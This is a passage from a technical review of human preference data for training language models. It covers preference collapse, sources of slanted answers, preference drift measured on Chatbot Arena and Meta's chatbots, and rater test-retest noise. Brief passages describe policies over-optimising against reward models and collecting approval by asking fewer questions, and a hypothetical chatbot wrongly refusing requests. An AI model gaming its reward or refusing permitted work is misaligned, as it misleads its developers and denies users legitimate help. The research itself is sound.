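The researchers confirmed the effect on training by keeping the rater fixed and changing only the candidate answers. The rater was GPT-4o, instructed to choose whichever answer to a PRISM prompt was closer to a given value, such as tradition. When the answers were sampled independently from one Llama model or from PRISM's 21 models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the originals only about half the time, close to chance. When the researchers instead asked one Llama model for four responses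 with diverse values, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better about 70–90% of the time.

Because GPT-4o also judged the results, the experiment shows what training can pick up but doesn't show whether people would notice it. Still, the rater's preferences were the same in every condition, so the difference must come from the candidate answers. A developer who finds no effect from changing the raters should repeat the test with more varied answers before concluding that the groups agree.

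### When training removes the minority's answers

Preference collapse can remove the answers that a minority prefers, even with suitable raters, varied candidates and an accurate reward model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set the penalty strength $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which is weak enough for training to almost eliminate the answer that 20% of raters prefer.

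The starting model can make the problem worse. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two open models, and compared how likely each model was to write one rather than the other. The probabilities were often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' predictions were much more even. Suppose a reward model predicts that raters will split 60–40 between two answers, but the starting model is 99 times as likely to write the less popular one. At $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would give the majority's preferred answer only 1.5% of the time.

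Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximising the average reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that in planning tasks, variety kept falling without a penalty, while a penalty preserved some of it if the base model was reasonably capable. These findings are compatible because a penalty preserves more variety than no penalty, but the variety it preserves comes from the starting model rather than the raters, and little of it survives at the usual penalty strengths.

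Losing variety is sometimes an improvement. If 20% of raters chose a wrong answer because they misread the question, the policy should drop it. Slocum and colleagues note that much of the disagreement in Anthropic's public dataset may be random error. They found that their method, which lets developers preserve more variety, worked best when it preserved less variety than the raters showed.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that scoring answers one at a time cannot reveal collapse, because every answer may be good by itself. A developer can instead sample 200 answers to the same prompt, sort them by the view they express, and compare the shares with the raters' split. This is more informative than comparing the probabilities of two particular texts, since a policy can express one view in many wordings. If the reward model predicts an 80–20 split and only 1% of the answers express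 the minority view, the loss happened during policy training. The developer can confirm this by training again with the same reward model and a stronger penalty.

The harm is smaller if users can still get the missing answer by asking for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this by fine-tuning three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, always favouring one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which were left out of training. They also became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, and this decline was greater with more training or a weaker penalty.

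In most of the failures, the models could no longer tell which answer matched the view they were supposed to take. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama model only to identify the matching answers. Its success at following the instructions rose from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its usual preference without instructions. The experiment used completely one-sided training data, so ordinary mixed data may do less damage. Developers can easily run the same check by asking the policy for the kind of answer a minority prefers and having members of that group judge the result.

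### Other causes of one-sided answers

Raters are only one possible source of a slant. For each possible cause, a developer can change one thing, hold the rest fixed and see whether the answers change:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Remove or rewrite it | The same trained model gives less one-sided answers |
| Pretraining | Sample answers before any training on preferences, from more than one base model | The slant is already present and varies with the base model |
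| Written rules | Remove or rewrite the training data based on the rule | The slant follows the rule |
| Similar candidates | Give the same raters more varied answers | Their choices now change the policy |
| Preference collapse | Strengthen the penalty, with the same reward model | The minority's answers return |
| Over-optimisation | Have people judge copies of the policy saved at different points in training | The reward keeps rising while every group's approval falls |
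| Rater pool | Change only the raters | Each group prefers the policy trained on its own choices |

Testing the system prompt, the text that the developer places before the user's message, is easiest because it requires no training. A bank's chatbot may avoid discussing religion only because its system prompt tells it to discuss banking. If rewriting the prompt doesn't reduce the slant, the slant probably comes from training. Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that training can also weaken a model's ability to follow an instruction to take another view.

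Testing whether the gap came from pretraining requires answers from earlier versions of the model. Suppose the starting model mentions the Pell Grant in 5% of its answers to students and the trained policy mentions it in 4%. Then the raters did not create the omission, although different raters might have corrected it. Christian and colleagues traced the difference between their Llama and Gemma reward models to the underlying language models, whose word probabilities showed the same difference, even in the versions that had only been pretrained. If the slant first appears after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers used in that stage are a more likely source.

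Written rules can have the same effect as a narrow rater pool. Ali and colleagues criticize constitutional AI for this, arguing that principles fixed in advance bypass disagreement between people. When a language model ranks answers by such principles, the developer can have it rank the same pairs again with one principle removed. If its choices change more than they do when it repeats the task with every principle in place, the removed principle affects the training signal. Outsiders can't run this test, but they can check whether the slant is limited to subjects that the published rules cover. A slant that matches a rule may be deliberate, in which case the developer should defend the rule rather than look for new raters.

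Over-optimisation happens when the policy learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. Gârbacea argues that pooled reward models are especially vulnerable, because averaging inconsistent choices creates accidental patterns for the policy to exploit. A stronger penalty reduces both over-optimisation and preference collapse, so strengthening it isn't enough to tell them apart, but judgments from each group can help. If rewards rise across later versions of the policy but both the majority and the minority like the answers less, over-optimisation is the likely cause. If only the minority likes them less, the policy is probably following the majority's preferences too closely.

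## Testing whether preferences have moved since the data were collected

Three changes can make old choices look out of date. Preference drift is a change in which of two unchanged answers people prefer. Standard drift is a change in how good an answer must be before people accept it, though their ranking of answers may stay the same. Output shift is a change in the answers, caused by a change in the policy or the prompts rather than in the raters.

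Suppose that in 2024 most people preferred the short answer about the wine stain but thought both answers were acceptable. If most people now prefer the long answer, their preferences have drifted and the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. If they still prefer the short answer but no longer find either acceptable, only their standard has drifted and the ranking is still right. If the policy now answers with a video script, which no rater saw in 2024, the reward model's score for it is unreliable even though nobody has changed their mind.

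A developer can look for these changes by having people judge the same pair again, or by training a reward model on old choices and testing it on newer ones.

### Judging the same pair again

A frozen pair is two saved answers, or two unchanged models, that people judge again at later dates. Saved answers give the stricter test because the prompt also stays the same. Unchanged models write new answers to whatever people ask, so judgments of them can change because the questions have changed, even if preferences have not.

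To run the test, a developer saves a few hundred prompts with two answers each and shows them to comparable raters at regular intervals, for example every six months, with the same instructions and layout. Raters should choose the better answer and say whether each answer is acceptable. A change in the choices points to preference drift, and a change only in what raters accept points to standard drift.

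For a single pair, the developer needs about 350 raters at each date to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in an answer's support from 70% to 60%. With many pairs, the developer needs far fewer judgments of each and can average the squared changes across pairs. Squaring keeps changes in opposite directions from canceling out. If a share $p$ of people prefers one answer and $n$ raters judge the pair at each date, chance alone produces an average squared change of $2p(1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.6$ and $n = 50$, this is 0.0096, the square of about 10 percentage points. If the average squared change in the data is 0.0146, the excess is 0.005, so the typical real change is about 7 points.

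The same calculation for two separate groups in the first week gives a baseline for this excess. (One rater giving different answers on different days may be a slip and not a change of mind, which is a separate problem.)

### The Chatbot Arena study of unchanged models

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) applied the frozen-pair idea to Chatbot Arena on a very large scale. Visitors to the site write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and pick the better one, call it a tie, or say both are bad. They learn the models' names only after voting, so a model's reputation cannot sway them.

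The researchers kept only votes on models whose versions were fixed, such as gpt-4-0613 and open models with published weights. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models at different times. This gave them 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models from May 2023 to August 2024. They then fitted this regression:

$$\text{BothBad}_i = \alpha_{p} + \beta\, t_i + \gamma \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

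$\text{BothBad}_i$ is 1 if vote $i$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, and $t_i$ is the number of months since 1 May 2023. The optional term $\gamma \cdot x_i$ adjusts for features of the prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error term. Each pair of models $p$ has its own baseline $\alpha_p$, so $\beta$ depends only on how verdicts changed within each pair. Suppose voters rejected both answers 25% of the time for a weak pair in 2023 and 10% of the time for a strong pair in 2024. The baselines absorb that difference, whereas pooling the votes would make it look as if people had become easier to please.

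For a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The average share over the whole period was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Across the whole site, the share only rose from 19.4% in the first month to 20.6% in the last, even though the models had improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win.

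The direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that people judged for only about two months, so the 15-month trend combines many short, overlapping trends. Among the few pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

A change in who was voting cannot explain all of this. Among 24,508 voters whose votes spanned at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though with a larger standard error of 0.68. Newcomers became harsher too. For each month later that a voter arrived, their first recorded verdict on a given pair was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad". Seeing an especially strong model in one vote did not make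 people harsher in the next, so a brief contrast effect is an unlikely cause.

Voters' relative judgments hardly moved in 2024. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time, with a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). Over the 7.4 months of 2024 in the data, that rules out a change of more than about 2 points either way, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, but few people were voting then, and they were comparing a small set of early models.

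Preferences may also have drifted somewhat even if the average stayed flat. For instance, voters could have come to prefer shorter answers while the stronger models won just as often. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that opposite changes in individual pairs could cancel out.

They also checked whether something other than the voters had changed:

| Possible explanation | Votes or adjustment used | Rise in "both are bad" per month |
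|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Adjusted for language, code, maths and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 points |
| Harder prompts | Only easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 points |
| Vendors ran the models differently | Only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 points |
| Vendors ran the models differently | Only models with stable answer length | 1.16 points |
| New page design | Only changes between major updates to the page | 2.61 points |
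| New page design | Only changes between updates of any size | 1.03 points |
| Surge of visitors in August 2024 | Without that week | 1.56 points |

The trend remains after every check, but the prompt checks are the least conclusive because the log contains no prompt or answer text. The recorded features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded features distorted the trend as much as the recorded ones, and all features together explained 10% of the variation, the rise would still be 0.98 points a month.

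Prompts on the site do change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 post from the site's operators, reports a substantial increase in coding and hard prompts. It also reports a fall in instruction-following prompts, but attributes this largely to a stricter classifier. The difficulty tags in the vote study avoid that problem because one language model labelled all the prompts by the same criteria.

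The "frozen" models may also have changed. Of 40 models whose answer lengths the researchers checked, only eight passed the test for stability, and "both are bad" votes rose less for those eight than overall. The site identifies voters by network address, so its records can merge people who share an address or split one person who uses several. Arena's voters also choose to spend time comparing chatbots, so other users' standards may have risen more slowly. The data stop in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards kept rising as models improved over the next two years.

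### Why a shared change in standards cancels out

The Arena result sounds like bad news for reward models, but a rise in standards need not affect a model trained on comparisons. Suppose that by date $t$ raters have become stricter and value every answer $c_t$ points lower than before. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of preferring A to B is then

$$\sigma\big((r_A - c_t) - (r_B - c_t)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

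The change $c_t$ cancels as long as it is the same for both answers, even if it differs between raters or prompts. The trained policy does not change either, because lowering every score by the same amount does not affect the ratio between any two answers' probabilities.

A change in people's standard, $c_t$, does not cancel out when they rate one answer at a time. If the chance of a thumbs-up is $\sigma(r - c_t)$, an answer worth 1 point gets approval 73% of the time when $c_t = 0$ and 50% of the time when $c_t = 1$. Suppose a developer collected thumbs-up labels for an old model's answers, worth 1 point each, when $c_t = 0$, and for a new model's answers, worth 2 points each, when $c_t = 1$. Both get 73% approval, so a reward model trained on the pooled labels would score them equally, even though people comparing them directly would choose the new answer 73% of the time.

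Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta repeatedly retrained its social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one step, the team picks the most suitable model for each prompt from a pool and has it write several answers. The best answer becomes training data if its reward score reaches a set threshold. If users' preferences change, a threshold that once matched what they accepted may let through answers they would now reject.

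Thumbs-up labels have other faults that can be mistaken for drift. Nie and colleagues found that users often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to an early clarifying question, so a policy that asks fewer questions could collect more approval even if users' preferences had not changed. Users also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team used its thumbs-up model to help choose training examples but not as a direct reward.

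Some developers turn ratings into comparisons so that shifts in a rater's standards cancel out. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this with scores that people give in real time as they watch a system's behaviour. It compares only scores that a person gave within a short window, ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale, and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the resulting pairs.

The cancellation fails if raters become stricter about something that only one of the answers does. In the wine-stain example, the short answer led by 0.847 points and 70% of raters chose it. If people lose patience with long answers and the long one drops by 0.5 points, the short one's share rises to 79%, which is preference drift whatever the cause. Closer scrutiny could also widen the gap between a good answer and a flawed one without changing their order.

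The way a developer counts "both are bad" votes can also make a preference seem to weaken when it hasn't. Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for both models in calculating ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and ordinary ties make up 19% of all votes. If "both are bad" votes rise from 16% to 30%, replacing decisive votes, the stronger model's score falls from 61% to 58.5%. The fitted gap between the models shrinks by about a fifth, even though the stronger model still wins two thirds of decisive votes. Leaving out "both are bad" votes avoids this, but it also removes the prompts on which both models did badly.

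The flat ranking in 2024 fits the cancellation argument well, but it is indirect evidence about reward models because the researchers did not train one on early votes and test it on later ones.

### Correcting absolute ratings with frozen pairs

If standards have risen by a similar amount for all models, the developer can use verdicts on frozen pairs to estimate that amount and subtract it from other ratings. This is called re-anchoring.

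Chen and colleagues tested it on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated how much "both are bad" votes had risen by each month, using only pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted these estimates from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards, the average was 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise.

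Suppose users reject 15% of a chatbot's answers in January and 22% in May, while rejections of frozen reference models rise by 6 points. Only 1 point of the 7-point increase is specific to the chatbot, and with ordinary sample sizes that 1 point could easily be due to chance. Without the reference models, the developer might have spent weeks looking for a fault in the chatbot.

Re-anchoring removes any change that the models share, whatever its cause. If visitors started asking every model harder questions, the correction would remove that effect too. Its success on Arena therefore shows that the models shared the drift, but not that the voters caused it. Saved answers to saved prompts would make a better reference, because the questions would also stay the same.

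A developer should also keep the uncorrected rejection rate. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, a rate that holds the 2023 standard constant will hide real dissatisfaction.

### Training on old choices and testing on new ones

Many developers have no frozen pairs but do have dated comparisons. They can train a reward model on choices made up to one date and measure how well it predicts later ones. To interpret the result, they can compare it with the old model's accuracy on held-out choices from its own period and with a retrained model's accuracy on the later choices. If the retrained model also does badly, the later choices may simply be harder to predict.

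Nie and colleagues report this kind of test on four batches of comparisons from late 2024. For the static data, annotators read an existing conversation and compared possible replies. Each reward model learned from all the data up to the date in the first column. Bold figures are for batches newer than the model's training data.

| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
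|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | **57.2%** | **55.8%** | **57.5%** |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | **55.7%** | **55.5%** |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | **61.9%** |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on later batches was mostly between 55% and 60%. It was lower, between 50% and 55%, on interactive data, where annotators chatted with the model and compared its replies at each turn. Retraining with the December batch included raised accuracy on that batch from 61.9% to 74.2% for static chats and from 54.6% to 66.9% for interactive ones.

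The September model lost about 15 points by the next batch, 25 days later, and then almost nothing more by the end of December. This apparent change in preferences does not fit gradual drift, which should cause a small loss at first and a larger one later. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found a gradual pattern when they tested 19 open models on dated questions. The older a model's test score was, the worse it predicted the model's current score, with no sudden break between 1 and 48 months. Their tests involved tasks such as classifying patents, not people's preferences, but they show what gradual change looks like in a date-split test.

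The bottom row of the table is another reason to doubt that preferences drifted. The December reward model predicted 74.2% of choices in both the September and December batches. If annotators had come to prefer the opposite answers, a single model with no information about dates should have fit at least one batch poorly, unless the content of the conversations revealed which batch they came from. Nie and colleagues attribute the batches' compatibility to keeping their annotation guidelines almost unchanged.

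Output shift could easily produce the same pattern. Meta kept releasing new versions of the chatbot during this period, and features such as refusals and emoji use varied widely between versions. Suppose a reward model correctly ranks 90% of pairs in which one answer wrongly refuses a request, and 55% of all other pairs. If half the pairs in September include such a refusal, its accuracy is 72.5%. If a new version of the chatbot cuts that share to 5%, accuracy drops to about 57%, although no annotator has changed their mind. Accuracy then stays at that level until the developer retrains the reward model.

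This can happen even without a new release. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two separate problems. Annotators' labels can change over time, and a policy can learn to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The book suggests calibration tasks and periodic audits for the annotators, but these would not fix the policy's answers.

The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to combine the date split with frozen pairs. The developer has raters judge September's answers again in December, then tests the September reward model on their new choices. The figures below are hypothetical.

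| Answers from | Choices from | Accuracy if only the answers changed | Accuracy if only preferences changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | September | 72% | 72% |
| September | December | 72% | 60% |
| December | December | 57% | 60% |

Even if accuracy falls on the old answers, the reward model may still rank them correctly. If support for the answer it ranks higher drops from 70% to 60%, its accuracy on that pair falls by 10 points, but it still agrees with the majority.

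Noise in the test choices can also hide a real difference. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. When they tested on one annotator's choice per pair, picked at random, training improved the standard reward model's accuracy by at most about 1 point. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy improved by about 4 points. A date-split test on single judgments could miss a change of that size.

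Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a date-split test in which people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The researchers generated the patients at random in the same way in every session, so output shift was impossible. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices in one session and tested it on that person's later choices. For the 153 least consistent of 404 participants, the error rate rose significantly over time in three of four cases, each with a different training session. The trend was weaker for the other participants.

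This is better evidence of change in people than Meta's figures. But the researchers identified the inconsistent participants from the same sessions, so some rise in error among them is unsurprising. The study also lasted two weeks at most, and choosing between patients is very different from choosing between chatbot answers.

### Longer studies of preferences between AI answers

Nobody appears to have published a study in which comparable people chose between the same saved AI answers at dates a year or more apart. The Arena study covers 15 months, but its models wrote new answers to new prompts. Two shorter studies come closer to this design in other ways.

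Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Each person used one of five fixed versions of the same Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings differed little between warmer and colder versions throughout the month.

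This is the strongest evidence that what people like in an AI model can change in a way that would not cancel out when two models are compared. Ratings of the warm versions fell while ratings of the cold ones rose, so a general rise in standards cannot explain the change. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will like a warm, personal style in the long run.

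But nobody in the study compared two versions directly, and the change came from each person's growing familiarity with one chatbot. A new user might well react as the participants did on their first day. If so, collecting first impressions every year would not solve the problem, and a developer would need judgments from people who have used the model for weeks.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had people rate the same conversation twice. A browser extension asked for a rating after a chat about, say, travel plans, and again when it detected a related event such as a booking confirmation. When people changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer, they mostly lowered it. They attributed the change to what they had learned from checking the answer, not to the passage of time. A rater who never acts on an answer may therefore miss faults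 that a user later finds. The study had only eight participants, 71 follow-up ratings and two weeks of data, so it mainly shows that the method is workable.

Researchers could start a longer study now using public data. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) lists two Arena datasets that include the text of the answers, one with 106,134 votes from June to August 2024 and one with 135,634 from April to July 2025. Researchers could show a sample of the answer pairs to current Arena voters. If a pair has only one original vote, they could not measure a change on that pair alone, but they could check across the sample whether current voters choose the longer, warmer or more cautious answer more often than the original voters did.

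## Telling a change of mind from noise

Comparing two groups of raters at different dates can show that opinion has moved, but not whether any one person has changed their mind. To find that out, a developer needs a test–retest check, which means asking the same rater the same question again and recording how often the answer changes. Some answers will change even though the rater's view has not, and a developer who ignores this noise may mistake it for preference drift or a minority view.

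### Four reasons for a changed answer

A rater who chose the short answer about the wine stain in January and the long one in July may have come to prefer the long answer. They may also have clicked on the wrong answer, had no settled preference and judged each time by whatever they happened to notice, or taken "better" to mean quicker to read in January and more thorough in July.

| Reason for the change | Test | Result that would point to it |
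|---|---|---|
| Slip | Add pairs with an obvious winner, and ask raters to confirm each choice | Raters get obvious pairs wrong or take choices back |
| Judgment made up on the spot | Repeat the question soon afterwards with the answers swapped or the wording changed | The choice changes with the presentation |
| Different reading of the question | Ask about each quality separately, such as accuracy and brevity | Those judgments hold steady while the overall choice changes |
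| Real change of view | Ask again months later, and then once more | The new choice lasts, and flips are more common than in a quick repeat |

Careless mistakes seem to be uncommon among attentive raters. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices throughout ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people went against their usual choice less than 1% of the time on three easy cases, and 12–14% of the time on three controversial ones. They had to confirm every choice, and went back less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that went against their usual choice, so haste is an unlikely cause. Most of the instability was on close calls, where a person may be indifferent and could record that if given a "no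 preference" button.

Judgments made up on the spot are harder to rule out. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On 200 occasions, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They did not notice or object 91% of the time. This suggests that many raters are not firmly committed to their choices, but the page did not show the two answers side by side, and some people's explanations still matched the answer they had originally chosen. Wu did not ask anyone to choose again, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many choices would change.

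Retesting raters can also fail to reveal that they interpret a term differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of one rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each keeps to their own interpretation, both will answer consistently on a retest, and their disagreement will look like a conflict of preferences.

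Raters who remember their first choice tend to repeat it, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also reversed the order of the two answers and used pairs of identical answers to check attention. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But those raters were judging how similar two answers were, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better one.

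### Estimating how many preferences have changed

A quick repeat measures everyday noise, and a developer can subtract that noise from a later result. Suppose each rater has a preferred answer but picks the other one with probability $e$, independently each time. If nobody's preference changes, two choices differ only when exactly one of them is a slip. The flip rate is then

$$f_0 = 2e(1-e)$$

With $e = 0.08$, this is 14.7%. Now suppose that a share $d$ of preferences has reversed by the second date. A rater whose preference has reversed gives two different answers unless exactly one is a slip, so the later flip rate is

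$$f_1 = (1-d)f_0 + d(1-f_0), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d = \frac{f_1-f_0}{1-2f_0}$$

If 14.7% of choices flip when repeated the same day and 22% flip after six months, then $d = 0.073/0.706$, or about 10%. Subtracting one flip rate from the other would give only 7.3%, because a slip can make a changed preference look unchanged.

With 500 independent repeats at each interval, the 95% confidence interval for $d$ runs from about 4% to 17%. With 75 at each interval, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the same flip rates would be weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

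The estimate will be too high if the same-day baseline understates noise, either because raters remember their earlier choices or because a mood that lasts all day affects both answers. Repeating the question after a few days reduces both problems. The estimate will be too low if real changes are concentrated on close calls, where noise hides more of them. The developer should calculate both flip rates from the same people, since those who return after six months may be more careful than those who drop out.

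The direction of the flips is stronger evidence of a change of mind than their number. Suppose raters make the same 1,000 choices between a short and a long answer at two dates, and 220 flip. If nobody has changed their mind and slips are equally common at both dates, about 110 flips should go each way, however popular either answer is. If 10% of preferences have changed, all toward the long answer, about 153 flips should go toward it and 67 toward the short one. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million tries.

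The direction of the flips helps to rule out carelessness in July, which the formula would count as a change of mind. Carelessness adds flips in both directions. Even if 70% of raters preferred the short answer, enough extra slips to produce 220 flips would split those flips only about 127 to 93. The developer must re-ask both raters who chose the short answer and raters who chose the long one, because if only the first group is re-asked, every flip will be toward the long answer. An even split does not prove that nobody changed their mind, since people may have moved in opposite directions.

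Asking a third time, soon after the second, can help in that case. Half of the raters who flipped only because of a slip would repeat their second choice, because the slip was equally likely to have been in either answer. About 92% of those who had really changed their minds would repeat it. In the example, about two thirds of all raters who flipped would do so.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly treats a rater's lasting interpretation and passing noise as separate influences on a label. If each rater judges each pair only once, a developer cannot separate the two effects.

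### Repeated choices about kidney patients

Keswani and colleagues ran the largest of these retests, with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of hypothetical kidney patients, described by eight features such as the years of life a transplant would add, number of dependents and time on the waiting list. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. Sessions were about two days apart on average.

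Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, and they did so more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The flip rate, meaning how often someone's answer changes when a pair is repeated, is higher. A 6% departure rate gives a flip rate of about 11%, and a 20% departure rate gives one of 32%.

The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, though the correlation was only −0.12. This is some evidence of real change, because independent slips at a constant rate would not produce this pattern, but growing fatigue could also explain it.

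The 153 people who were least stable on both measures were harder to predict than the 147 who were most stable. Their error rate was 16 points higher with models trained on each person's own choices, and 5 points higher with a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a slip. In the date-split test, error rose over time only for the unstable group.

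This is good evidence that choices collected once can poorly predict the same person's choices a week later, though it covers only days and does not cover chatbot answers. The paper also combines repeats within and across sessions in one figure, so readers cannot use the formula to calculate how many people changed their minds.

### Repeated judgments of chatbot answers

Ghafouri and colleagues checked PRISM's sliding-scale ratings for inconsistency and found 44 cases in which a person scored identical answers from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

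The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a judgment made up on the spot, four a mistake in doing the task, and only one a real but unsettled view. These shares describe only inconsistent ratings, because the researchers left out people who gave similar scores twice. They also classified the cases by reading them, without asking the raters. PRISM often showed several answers together, so the rater might have given the greeting 10 beside a better answer and 100 beside a worse one. A rater's standards could also drift, lowering a rating without changing which answer the person prefers.

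The paper's broader estimates for PRISM differ too much to show how common inconsistency is. In its main results, 20% of 683 pairs of ratings count as inconsistent, compared with 55% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check that uses the same threshold for similarity between prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used the *PluriHarms* dataset (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They considered the prompts in each of three pairs to be the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to one request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. But raters as a group scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other, so many may have read them as different requests.

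*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies choices closer to those used to train a reward model. People compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal memories. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time.

| Original preference | Same answer favoured after three days |
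|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |

Participants could also say that the answers were about the same, so the other 32% may include moves to a tie and is not the flip rate used in the formula. With only ten people, the difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. Still, three days is a short time for views to change, so a developer who saw 30% of choices change after a year should not assume that the passage of time caused the changes.

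### Noise can imitate dissent, and filtering can remove it

If every rater prefers answer A but chooses the wrong answer by mistake 8% of the time, 8% of choices will go to answer B although nobody prefers it. If 25% of choices go to B at the same error rate, the share of raters who really prefer B is $(0.25-0.08)/(1-2\times0.08)$, or about 20%. Retesting the raters who chose B can separate those who prefer it from those who chose it by mistake, because the first group will choose B again 92% of the time and the second only 8% of the time.

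Some disagreement between people is therefore no greater than one person's disagreement with themselves across sessions. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of possible comparisons, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Even someone following a fixed rule would have reached only 89%, because fitting a model to one session adds error. The 7-point gap between 80% and 73% is better evidence of different values than the full 27% disagreement between people.

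Leaving the noise in the data also harms the reward model. Wu trained reward models on comparisons with some of the labels reversed. Reversing 30% of the labels did far more damage when they were the closest calls than when they were the clearest ones, and people's choices are least stable on close calls. Ordinary accuracy was a poor indicator of the damage, since reversing a random 10% of labels lowered it by only 0.9 points.

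Removing inconsistent raters to reduce noise can also remove real dissent. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, but their appendix gives a smaller effect. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and found that drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts, and the 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together. Drawing from a random half would also have changed some verdicts, so a developer needs to compare the effect of removing inconsistent raters with the effect of removing raters at random.

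The researchers also defined inconsistency differently in this test, as how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to random sets of the same person's scores. Someone who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous would therefore seem inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores again next year.

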